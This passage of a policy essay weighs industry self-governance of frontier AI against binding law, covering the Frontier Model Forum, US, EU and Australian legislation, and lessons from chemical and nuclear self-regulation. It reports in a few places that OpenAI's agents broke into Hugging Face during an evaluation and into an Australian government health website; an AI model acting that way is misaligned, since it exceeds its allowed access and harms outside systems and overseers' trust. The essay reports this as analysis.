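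The best objection is that a legislature can leave the details to a faster public body. China has done something like this. Its rules for generative AI took effect in August 2023, and Hadfield and Clark report that a state-authorised standards organisation had turned them into numerical tests by 2024. A developer must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Its model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse, and may refuse no more than 5 percent of those it should answer.

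China's rules show that a government can write technical rules quickly, though they may not be a good test. Nobody yet knows how they affect the quality and cost of Chinese models, and a one-party state can act without much of the debate that slows a democracy. Private bodies can also be slow when their members disagree or have legal worries, and the Forum took 20 months to agree on how to share information.

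As long as AI keeps changing quickly, the rules for it will need to change quickly too, which could justify leaving technical details out of statutes permanently. But the need for speed is not a reason for the people who set those details to be accountable to the companies.

### Expertise

Ball argues that a government regulator would tend to defer to AI developers because they know more about their models than any official does. He also argues that it would be slow to adopt new technology and short of money, like the federal bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips. Both parties in Congress have often supported that bureau's work, but it lacks the funding and computer systems to do it properly. He suggests that philanthropists could pay for private bodies instead.

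But governments can hire experts too. Ball concedes in a footnote that the British and American AI safety institutes had by most accounts hired capable people, so he doesn't count hiring among the problems peculiar to government. Private bodies would also have to recruit from the frontier companies, and some recruits would own shares in those companies. He suggests that these recruits might have to sell their shares, or that a law might limit how many former industry employees a body can have. Both precautions are sensible, but the limit would give up some of the expertise that was supposed to make private bodies better.

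This argument therefore supports only a temporary arrangement. Schuett and colleagues accept that developers start with better information and conclude that the state should catch up quickly. But the arrangement risks becoming permanent because it relieves the government of the need to learn. If private bodies did all the testing for ten years, an agency might have nobody left who could judge whether the testing was done well.

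Ball designed his scheme for the transition to advanced AI, and thinks a quite different system may be needed afterwards.

### A small number of companies

Self-governance is easier when there are few companies to govern. Six companies can meet in one room, and if all the leading companies adopt a practice, smaller developers may copy it. Ball adds that having few frontier companies makes the field easier for the government to observe without a huge expansion of the state.

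That last point applies at least as well to a government regulator, because an agency that would be overwhelmed by a thousand companies might be able to oversee ten.

The small number of frontier developers also makes a market in regulation harder to run. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that if only two or three companies develop a certain kind of AI, there may not be enough business to support competing regulators. Suppose six developers share three certifiers equally. Each certifier has two clients and may lose half its income if it fails one of them, which would discourage it from doing so. Hadfield and Clark also hope to save the state effort by having it watch five or ten regulators instead of a thousand companies. At the frontier there might be nearly as many regulators as companies, so most of that saving would disappear.

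Any advantage from having only a few frontier companies is also likely to be temporary. Ball himself expects frontier capabilities to reach a much wider range of people soon after they appear. An understanding among today's leaders does not bind a company that enters next year, and a newcomer trying to catch up may have the strongest reason to skip an expensive test.

### Reach across borders

A company that sells a model in fifty countries would prefer not to satisfy fifty regulators. Governments find it very hard to agree on common rules. Hadfield and Clark cite an international effort to create a common system for regulating medical devices, which began in 1992 and had not succeeded after twenty years.

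Their alternative doesn't require governments to agree. They imagine seven private regulators that check facial recognition systems in different ways. Canada licenses all seven, while Japan and the United Arab Emirates each license only some. A company could enter all three markets by hiring one regulator that all three countries had licensed, although it might still have to meet a different target in each. Each country could still set its own goals and reject methods it didn't trust.

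A private body's reach across borders would depend on the states that recognise it. If Congress protected certified developers from lawsuits, a victim in France could still sue in a French court. A certificate from an American body would matter in Japan only if the Japanese government or Japanese customers chose to accept it. The Forum is in an even weaker position, since all six of its members are American and it has no authority over Chinese developers.

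Industry practices can also shape regulation through formal standards. Anderljung and colleagues note that World Trade Organization members have committed to using international standards in their own regulation as far as possible. A good testing method from industry could therefore spread to many countries without a new treaty if it became an international standard.

The problem of borders, unlike the shortage of expertise, will remain as governments learn more about AI. Private testers therefore have a plausible long-term role, as long as each government can decide which testers to accept and how much risk its citizens should bear.

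## The argument that self-governance holds off binding law, and what legislatures did

A government can decide which testers to accept only after it has passed a law giving it that power. From the day the Forum launched, critics suspected that the companies wanted to prevent such laws. But the critics in 2023 made several different charges, some of which conflict with each other.

### The sceptics of 2023

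In the Financial Times' *Major AI companies form group to research, keep control of AI* (2023), Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, called the companies' reassurances "an attempt to avoid regulation" and said that rules had to come from a government representing the people. If she was right about the motive, the Forum could serve that purpose without doing anything well, as long as legislators believed that the companies had the problem under control.

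Bender also thought the companies were turning attention away from present harms. She said talk of machines taking over distracted people from data theft, surveillance and insecure gig work. The Financial Times noted that the Forum's definition of a frontier model focused it on much more powerful future systems rather than the copyright and privacy questions regulators were then considering. At the time, the Federal Trade Commission was investigating whether OpenAI had used unfair or deceptive privacy and data security practices. Kate Devlin of King's College London made a similar but milder criticism in ITPro's *Big Tech AI alliance has ‘almost zero’ chance of achieving goals*. She welcomed the Forum in principle but thought its technical focus left out wider social questions.

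This fairly describes the Forum's work, which has concentrated on biological, cyber and similar risks. It is less convincing about legislatures, which can deal with more than one subject. American states enacted 131 AI bills in 2025, according to a trade association's count reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Only three states had a frontier safety statute by August 2026, so nearly all of those bills must have dealt with something else.

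Mark Fagan, who teaches public policy at Harvard, worried more about who would shape the law than about whether it would come. Confino (2023), in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members*, reported his view that any organisation trying to influence policymaking can count as a lobby, a much broader definition than the one behind the Forum's no-lobbying policy. Fagan expected regulators always to be behind developers, who know how they built a model and what data they used. But only officials can make a rule, and he thought they, not the companies, were responsible for preventing undue influence.

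Bender's charge and Fagan's lead to different predictions. If companies use self-governance to delay the law, there should be few laws. If they use it to shape the law, there may be many laws, but these should mostly require what the companies already do.

The charge that safety rules would entrench the leading companies came from Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai. He made it before the Forum existed, in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023), a response to the paper on frontier regulation by Anderljung and colleagues.

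Howard argued that nobody can make a general-purpose model incapable of harm, just as nobody can build a computer that can't be used to send a blackmail threat. In his view, a regulator who insists on safe models will therefore have to bar the public from using the models directly and allow only a narrow service, such as a chatbot. The companies' own staff will still have the full model, which is far more powerful than the service, and can use it to build the next one, so the companies' lead will grow. If newcomers also need a licence before they can match the leaders, they may never catch up. Howard wanted governments to regulate risky uses instead, and to require disclosure when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure.

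Howard and Bender both distrusted the companies. Bender wanted the government to constrain them soon, but Howard feared that the companies would get the constraints they asked for, and he would presumably have welcomed any delay to licensing.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, using a model that OpenAI had not released. This weakens Howard's premise that developing a model cannot be harmful, because a model does nothing until somebody uses it. Howard could reply that running an evaluation is a use, but a law that applied only when a company put a model into a product would not have covered this incident.

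Other critics concentrated on incentives. Rumman Chowdhury, who ran the non-profit Humane Intelligence, compared relying on AI developers to "asking oil and gas companies to solve climate change" in Marketplace's *Should the AI makers also be the AI regulators?* (2023). She still thought the Forum could be a step in the right direction if it quickly let in governments and civil society. Griffin, Mozilla's vice president of public policy, warned in *How to Avoid Repeating the Self-Regulatory Fallacy with AI* (2023) that politicians had trusted technology companies in the same way when social media began.

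Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, doubted that the Forum would work. She told ITPro that the chance of fierce competitors agreeing on a useful solution and getting it adopted everywhere was "practically zero". But she thought the companies might find solutions that governments could then enforce, which would make the Forum a step toward law.

### The companies' reply

The founders said little in answer to these charges. When Confino asked for comment, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft referred him to their press release, and Anthropic did not respond.

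The companies' best reply was that they had already asked for regulation. Altman had invited "regulatory interventions" when he testified to Congress in May 2023, and all four of the Forum's founders had signed commitments that they intended to last only until regulations took effect.

By July 2026 three chief executives had gone much further. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) set out their proposals:

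- Amodei of Anthropic wanted a federal agency, modelled on the aviation regulator, that could block a model's release from its first day.
- Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted an industry-funded standards body under federal oversight. It would begin with voluntary reviews, which could later become a condition of selling in the market.
- Altman wanted an international forum, led by the United States, that would certify companies and countries and use access to frontier models as leverage.

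Later that month, Altman told reporters at the Capitol that he was open to mandatory testing before release, but added that the "right version matters a lot". He also said that independent federal audits made a lot of sense, according to notes the AI commentator thezvi collected in *AI #179 Part 2*.

A company that wanted no law would be unlikely to propose an agency with the power to block its own products, so these statements count against the simplest form of Bender's charge, at least by 2026. They don't address Fagan's argument or ease Howard's worry about newcomers. As Axios pointed out, newcomers would find certification much harder than the leading companies would.

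A company also risks little by supporting a federal agency that Congress is not about to create. The Next Web's *AI’s fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing* reports that all three executives preferred American national leadership to a patchwork of state rules. That preference may be sincere, but it can also serve as an argument against a state bill that is much closer to passing.

### Why a promise might stop a law

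In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) explained how openly voluntary promises, like those AI companies made in 2023, could hold off legislation. Laws are hard to win because the people who want one must find out how a problem affects them, agree on a remedy and then press for it against an industry with fewer members and better information. If the industry gives them enough of what they want, they may decide the rest isn't worth the effort.

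Their subject was pollution. In the working-paper version, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998) describe a game with three stages:

1. Firms choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily, which may be none.
2. Consumers see what the firms have done and decide whether to organise. If they do, both sides lobby, and the government may require further cuts.
3. Firms produce and sell their goods under whatever controls now apply.

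The firms look ahead and seek the smallest voluntary cut that would leave consumers with nothing to gain by organising. They will make that cut if it costs them less than the political fight and the law that would follow.

Voluntary action holds off legislation only when it is neither extremely hard nor very easy for consumers to organise. If it is extremely hard, the firms are safe from legislation and do nothing. If it is very easy, consumers will press for a law unless the firms do almost everything it would require, so the firms may give up on voluntary action and wait for the law.

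Suppose, using invented numbers, that a statute on AI testing would be worth 100 to the public and would cost 30 to win, for a net gain of 70. If the industry voluntarily adopts safeguards worth 75, the statute would add only 25, less than the cost of winning it, so nobody campaigns for it. The industry has held off the law, but the public is better off, with a gain of 75 instead of 70.

Now suppose the industry claims to have supplied 75 but has delivered only 40. If people knew this, they would campaign for a statute, which would add 60 at a cost of 30 and leave them with 70. But they believe the claim, so they don't campaign and get only 40.

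Self-governance stopped the statute in both cases, so stopping a statute is not harmful in itself. The harm depends on whether outsiders can check what the industry delivers. If they can't, the public should campaign for the statute unless it is very confident that the industry is honest. With these numbers, the public gains 5 by trusting an honest industry and loses 30 by trusting a dishonest one, so it would need to think the odds of honesty are better than six to one, or about 86 percent.

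Maxwell and colleagues reach a more favorable result because they assume that consumers can see the voluntary measures and that firms can't reverse them. Their examples are a firm that builds cleaner technology into its factory and one that sells an environmental group the legal right to decide how the firm logs a forest. An AI developer, by contrast, can quickly rewrite its safety framework, perhaps after campaigners for a statute have moved on to other issues.

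Even under their assumptions, the result holds only if one side's lobbying doesn't greatly change how effective the other side's is. It also compares voluntary action only with the law consumers could have won. That law would itself tend to be too weak, because each consumer has little reason to pay for a campaign that benefits everyone.

Maxwell and colleagues studied 17 toxic chemicals whose release American law did not then limit. Total releases fell by 40 percent between 1987 and 1992. The researchers used membership in conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation, and found that releases per dollar of output were lower in states where more people belonged. They also allowed for the possibility that environmentalists prefer to live in clean states. The pattern fits their theory, but membership may go along with other pressures on companies, and the data start too late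 to show the earlier trend in releases.

The data exist because a federal law made companies report their releases. The best evidence for the model therefore depends on a legal duty to disclose, which let outsiders follow the industry's progress. Frontier AI companies had no such duty in July 2023, so Bender's scepticism about them is more reasonable than it would have been about a chemical plant.

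### What became law

Self-governance has not held off binding law altogether. The table lists the main measures since the Forum's launch.

| Measure | Main demands on frontier developers | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (United States) | Report very large training runs and the results of red-teaming | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| SB 1047 (California) | Write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, hire outside auditors | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
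| SB 53 (California) | Publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Much the same, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents | Law since December 2025, taking effect in January 2027 |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Let outside auditors check whether the company follows its own framework | Passed in 2026 |
| AI Act, duties for general-purpose models (European Union) | Test the most capable models, reduce serious risks, secure the models, report incidents | In application since August 2025 |
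| FRONTIER Act (United States) | Publish information on models, manage severe risks, report incidents, accept outside audits | Before a House committee, with a rewrite under way |
| AI Standards (Australia) | Meet six duties, including independent evaluation and rapid incident reports | Plan only, with no draft legislation |

So Bender's prediction has failed in Europe and in three American states, including California, where several Forum members are headquartered. It has held so far in Congress. In September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Representative Sam Liccardo said he had not yet seen a serious AI bill reach the floor.

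### Laws copied from company practice

Most of the measures in the table drew on what the companies were already doing. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 turned part of the July commitments into a reporting duty. It required any developer training a model with more than 10^26 operations (a hundred trillion trillion) to give the government the results of any red-teaming it did, but it did not require the developer to do any.

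Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. His party had attacked it in its 2024 platform for hindering innovation and spreading left-wing ideas. The party objected to the rules themselves and did not argue that the companies' promises had made them unnecessary. After the revocation, though, those promises were most of what remained at the federal level.

California copied company practice more openly. In SB 53's findings, the legislature stated that publishing a safety framework was already an industry best practice among major developers, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. The law requires the largest developers to publish a framework, with penalties of up to $1 million for a violation. Anthropic endorsed the bill partly because it would formalise what many developers already did. Developers must also describe how their frameworks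 take account of industry-consensus best practices, which gives the Forum's guidance a small legal role.

A large developer that ignores its own framework can now be breaking Californian law. But the legislature largely left developers to decide how much to promise in their frameworks, so a developer that writes a lax one and follows it may not be breaking the law.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was stricter than California's SB 53. It would have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that dropped the prohibition and brought the act close to the California law.

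Illinois added a limited outside check. Under SB 315, auditors assess whether a company is following its own framework, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. An auditor would therefore have to give a good report to a company that set its thresholds far too high but complied with them.

The European Union borrowed the most from the companies' own practices and also imposed the strictest requirements on them. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, regardless of their own policies. A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how developers can comply, including by adopting a safety and security framework much like those the companies had invented. Five of the Forum's six members signed the code. Meta refused, but the act still applies to it.

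All this fits Fagan's charge better than Bender's, but it doesn't prove undue influence. A legislator who needs a workable rule in a new field will naturally look at what the best companies do, and nobody else had written a safety framework to copy. The provisions that legislatures left out are better evidence of industry influence. California's SB 53 omits the outside audits that SB 1047 required, and New York dropped its prohibition on dangerous releases.

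Some opponents of regulation have the opposite worry from Bender's. They think voluntary arrangements help bring binding law closer. In June 2026, Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary system for the government to test frontier models. Transformer reported that Dean Ball, who proposed the licensed private bodies, called it a mistake because it was "clearly teeing up the infrastructure for a model licensing regime". Ball may be wrong about where the order leads.

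### Voluntary practice as an argument against law

Governments made the clearest attempt to use self-regulation to hold off a binding law. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed that the AI Act govern the most general models through codes of conduct, with no sanctions at first. French and German politicians wanted to protect their own young AI companies, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, neither of which belonged to the Forum. The proposal failed, and the final act contained binding duties and fines.

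SB 1047 was a harder test for the Forum's members because they had already made promises on the same subject. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, argued that it would require large developers to do the safety testing they had publicly committed to.

The members disagreed about the bill. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them, and then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. This is mixed evidence about the companies' motives, because the bill also let the state sue developers, and a company could sincerely want testing rules without wanting to face those lawsuits.

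In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill covered models according to their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings, and that smaller models might be just as dangerous. He did not say that voluntary safeguards were enough, and he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. Exactly a year later, he signed SB 53. The veto therefore delayed legislation by about a year and eliminated the bill's audit requirement and most of its liability provisions.

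Industry groups have mostly used other arguments. Broadband Breakfast describes a campaign against state AI laws by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group. CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, arguing that it would add to a fragmented set of rules, but he signed it. CCIA also estimates that overriding state laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, nearly all of it from extra tax revenue. That estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions about how much faster businesses would adopt AI. Neither argument depends on whether companies keep their safety promises.

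### Federal bills that limit the states

These arguments support federal preemption, which could hold off more law than any voluntary promise. In 2025, a budget bill in Congress included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal state statutes, so the administration still needed Congress to preempt them.

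In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that the draft would write CAISI, the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, into law with $100 million a year. Large developers would have to report serious safety incidents. In return, the draft would bar states for at least three years from regulating how companies develop frontier models.

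The draft took its transparency rules from California and New York, which had taken them from the companies. Its audit rules were tougher. According to Transformer, auditors licensed by CAISI would judge whether a company had followed its own plan and whether its precautions against catastrophic risks were adequate. Under the draft, auditors could only recommend changes, but an aide to Trahan said the introduced version would require companies to make those changes.

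Lawmakers then divided the draft. Eleven bills containing most of it cleared the House Science Committee in July, and the safety rules became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Its duties increase with the size of the developer (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). This partly addresses Howard's concern about small competitors, and the bill covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations.

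On a first look, thezvi found much of the bill not very binding and said it did not require companies to reduce catastrophic risk below any particular level. He also read its override of state law as permanent. Section 9(b) would have stopped states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

If Congress had passed that clause, New York could not have required an outside audit before each release, even if it concluded in 2028 that yearly audits were too slow. Company practice from about 2025, slightly strengthened, would have become the most that any state could require in those areas. This is the most serious form of the charge that self-governance shapes the law, because a weak federal statute with such a clause could block stronger state laws for years.

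The clause may not survive. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised bill that would make the federal rules a minimum and let more protective state laws stand. She had not released the text by 29 November. Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing that month and a combined bill ready for a vote in December, but Saxena also quoted him calling the process "frustratingly slow".

The November 2026 election has changed the bargaining. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats will have majorities in both chambers from January. In an exit poll cited by Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), 56 percent of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. Many of them may have been thinking about electricity bills rather than rogue models. Still,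 in the invented example, public anger lowers the cost of winning a statute. If that cost fell from 30 to 20, voluntary safeguards worth 75 would no longer be enough to discourage a campaign.

Crowell & Moring consider the scope and timing of any law uncertain because the president can still veto the incoming Congress's bills.

### Laws prompted by incidents

The attack on Hugging Face strengthened the case for the FRONTIER Act and for the state and European laws, but it did not cause them. The FRONTIER Act came two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack, and *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) discusses the two together and calls the bill the strongest federal proposal so far. Most of the bill's main ideas, however, were already in the June draft. The laws in California, New York and the European Union are older still, and Illinois had passed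 its bill by early June.

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a more direct response, the AI Kill Switch Act, on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), companies would have to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems, and the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown. Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day.

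The bill might not have covered the attack that prompted it. It applies only to incidents that happen outside structured testing and involve a system the company offers to others. OpenAI's agents began their attack inside a test, with an unreleased model. The bill also requires that the system earned at least $500 million in the previous year, which thezvi pointed out would exempt every new product at first. He expected the sponsors to fix this. In late November the bill was still in committee, although Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the end of the year.

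In Australia, the connection between an incident and legislation is much clearer. On 10 November 2026, the government published the recommendations of a review into how OpenAI's agents had got into a government health website. It called the incident unacceptable and OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. The same day, it announced that it would legislate for frontier AI. *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a note by the law firm Piper Alderman, lists six duties: security controls, management of serious risks, independent evaluation, rapid reporting of incidents, published safety frameworks, and keeping up with changes in the standards. A new regulator would enforce them.

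Several of these duties are also close to what the companies say they already do. But a government could punish them for failing to do it, and reporting incidents would no longer be voluntary. The Australian government evidently no longer trusted companies to volunteer bad news. Yet it also accepted a recommendation to explore legal protection for companies that report incidents and near misses, which is close to what the Forum had argued for in May.

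The plan is still very general. The government describes frontier AI as the "most sophisticated models at the cutting edge of current technological capability", a definition that would be about as hard to apply as the Forum's original one. It has not said which companies are covered, how fast they must report, how large the penalties will be or when the law will start. Piper Alderman expects much to depend on the drafting, and companies will have plenty of chances to influence it during the consultation.

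### The bills nobody wrote

Counting bills is a poor way to measure how much self-governance delays binding law, because firms may hold off a law before anyone introduces a bill. In the model of Maxwell and colleagues, firms that hold off a law do so before anyone campaigns for it. If a Senate aide had been drafting a testing requirement in July 2023 and dropped it after reading that seven companies had just promised to test their models, the requirement would not appear in any list of defeated legislation.

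It is just as plausible that the Forum made no difference. Congress failed for years to pass a general privacy law, even though no equivalent of the Forum was promising to protect privacy. Partisan disagreement and ordinary lobbying alone could explain the absence of a federal AI statute.

There is also no good comparison for judging the Forum's effect on legislation. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, two years before the Forum existed, so Europe's greater speed is weak evidence of that effect. The Forum's members sell their models in America, Europe and Australia, and could have reassured or annoyed legislators in any of those places. Even within the United States, the Forum began five days after the White House commitments, so nobody can separate their effects. The influence also runs both ways, because companies that expect a law have more reason to set up a body like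 the Forum.

The record rules out the strong claim that self-governance would prevent binding law everywhere, but it remains unclear whether self-governance delayed a federal statute by a year or two. Better evidence would have to come from abandoned drafts, company emails and accounts from people who considered introducing a bill and decided against it. Some of that evidence may emerge in 2027. Lau and colleagues report that the Democrats who are about to take over congressional committees have promised a long list of investigations into technology companies.

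## What self-regulation achieved in chemicals, nuclear power and online platforms

If the companies' promises did delay a federal AI statute, the harm depends on how much safety the companies provided in the meantime. Chemical makers, nuclear power operators and online platforms give some idea of what to expect. All three industries set up joint bodies after disasters or terrorism made the public angry at them. The chemical association let members that did badly grade themselves, the nuclear institute inspected them and told other chief executives the results, and the platforms' forum mostly left them alone.

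### Chemicals: Responsible Care

In 1984 a leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Canadian chemical makers launched a safety programme called Responsible Care the next year, and the main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted it in 1989. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent during the 1980s. Most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so no company could repair the industry's reputation alone.

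Members had to adopt six codes containing over 100 management practices. The codes required companies to have programmes but did not set the results. For example, a member had to keep reducing its waste but could choose by how much. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), point out that a member could meet this requirement by phasing out a toxic solvent or by using less paper in its offices. Each member assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist." The association could expel a persistent offender but had never done so.

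King and Lenox tested the programme using the emissions reports that federal law requires. They followed 3,606 facilities, owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for a facility of its size in the same line of business. Members made up about a tenth of the firms but owned roughly a third of the facilities.

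Dirtier firms were more likely to join. After joining, members reduced their emissions relative to their sector more slowly than non-members did. The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so members could truthfully advertise progress. But they were improving no faster than before 1990, while the rest of the industry had sped up.

This doesn't prove that joining made firms worse. Dirty companies had the most to gain from the programme's reputation, and they may also have found pollution harder to cut. When King and Lenox controlled for permanent differences between firms, the negative effect was no longer statistically significant, but that estimate relied only on the few firms that joined or left during the period. They were therefore more confident that the programme had not helped than that it had done damage.

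Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to account for the fact that firms choose whether to join. They studied 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001, and looked for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant they were measuring. Their earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, membership then costs the whole company less. Dow may then join, which makes its Louisiana plant a member too, although nothing in Louisiana has changed. If the Louisiana plant's emissions then change, membership is a more likely cause.

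By this method, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the increase offset nearly four years of that decline.

The method assumes that Dow doesn't use what it learns in New Jersey to clean up its operations in Louisiana. If it does, Responsible Care would look better than it was, so such learning can't easily explain the bad result. The size of the effect is less certain. In the draft, which used a smaller sample, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger mostly found no average effect on pollution per employee, though a few versions of the analysis showed a 7 to 9 percent increase in air pollution. They found no average reduction in either version of the paper.

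Membership could increase pollution by reducing the pressure on a company to behave well. King and Lenox call the programme a potential "smoke screen", because outsiders find it harder to tell good firms from bad ones when all of them follow the same code. *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?* (Li and Khanna, 2018) found that members received fewer planned federal workplace safety inspections, the kind that don't depend on a plant's current performance. The overall chance of an inspection was no lower, and the study concerned worker safety rather than pollution, but the voluntary programme does seem to have given its members some relief from binding rules.

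The programme did better on accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) examined 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants each year, a 69 percent reduction. Matching members with similar non-members lowered the estimate to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. The size of the effect is very uncertain, but both methods suggest that membership reduced accidents.

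The same programme did better on accidents than on pollution, possibly because an explosion destroys the company's own plant and damages the whole industry's reputation, while steady emissions mostly harm the neighbours. If so, self-regulation works best on dangers that harm the members themselves. An AI company has similar reasons to stop its agents from damaging its own servers, but weaker reasons to worry about a model that makes fraud slightly easier for strangers.

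### What certification added

The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported that the chemical industry answered criticism from King and Lenox by saying it had replaced its old codes with a modern management system and added a security programme with third-party verification. From 2005 every member had to obtain third-party certification of its management system.

Third-party certification seems to have made little difference. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) used data on 821 chemical plants from 1996 to 2010 to compare members with other plants before and after certification was introduced. It found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) studied 1,136 facilities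 over the same period and found no significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents. Both studies could have missed a small benefit, but they would probably have detected a large one.

The most likely explanation is that the auditors examined how a company managed its environmental goals rather than how much it polluted. A plant with modest goals could pass if it documented its work well. The audits in the new Illinois AI law have the same weakness.

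### Nuclear power: inspections and grades

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. That December the American nuclear industry created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). President Obama set up the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling after the 2010 spill, and the commission examined INPO as a possible model for oil companies.

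Like the Forum, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) has senior industry executives on its board and gets its funding from its members. But INPO had about 400 employees and a budget of $99 million in 2010, compared with the Forum's $3 million in 2025, and it sends employees to inspect its members' plants.

When the National Commission described the system, INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. Each team had about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for up to two years, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. They spent two weeks studying data from the site, two weeks at the plant, and another week or two writing up and reviewing their findings. They watched operators handle simulated emergencies, and they looked at maintenance, training and whether the plant corrected its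 mistakes. INPO avoided checklists because it did not want managers to make ticking boxes their goal.

INPO then graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president met privately with the chief executives of all 26 nuclear utilities and told them every site's grade. An executive whose plant had scored 4 had to explain why on the spot. A plant graded 5 had to shut down, though INPO had not given that grade since the late 1980s. Other utilities could then lend experts to the plants with poor grades.

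Bad grades also cost utilities money. The industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, could see the grades and charged lower premiums to the plants with the best grades. A utility that left INPO would have had to show the insurer that its oversight was equally good, and would have risked losing its cover.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, was the backstop for INPO's work. Joseph Rees, who wrote the standard study of INPO, called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The NRC ran its own inspections, met INPO four times a year and heard from INPO about serious problems at particular plants.

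### Peach Bottom

Rees's main example of INPO's power is Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems there, including employees asleep at work. INPO scheduled more inspections, met company officials and sent letters. According to a chronology by the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert, an INPO review a year later listed 431 shortfalls. INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to the company's chairman that standards were "unacceptably low" and would not improve until the chairman personally acknowledged the need for change.

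The company did not change enough. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered it to shut both reactors. According to the NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988), the agency no longer had reasonable assurance that the company would run the plant safely. The Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* reported that 33 control room operators had slept or neglected their duties.

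The National Commission credits INPO's concerns with prompting the shutdown, but the NRC's own papers make this less clear. In the staff paper *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company*, Stello (1988), the agency's executive director for operations, told the commissioners that the order came after NRC investigators had validated information early in their own inquiry. INPO's warnings may have made the agency more alert, but by then INPO had been complaining for more than two years without getting the plant fixed or closed.

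INPO had far more influence once the plant was shut. Philadelphia Electric announced a reorganisation in October 1987. The following January, in a confidential letter to a committee of the company's board, INPO (1988) described continuing "serious performance problems" at the plant and head office. Pate objected that most of the key jobs would stay with managers who had failed for years. The company's president resigned within weeks, and its chairman retired in April. According to an NRC assessment, the company produced a comprehensive plan only after considerable prodding by the agency and other outside organisations. The NRC let the plant restart in April 1989. By then, a company spokesman put the cost of the shutdown at $300 million.

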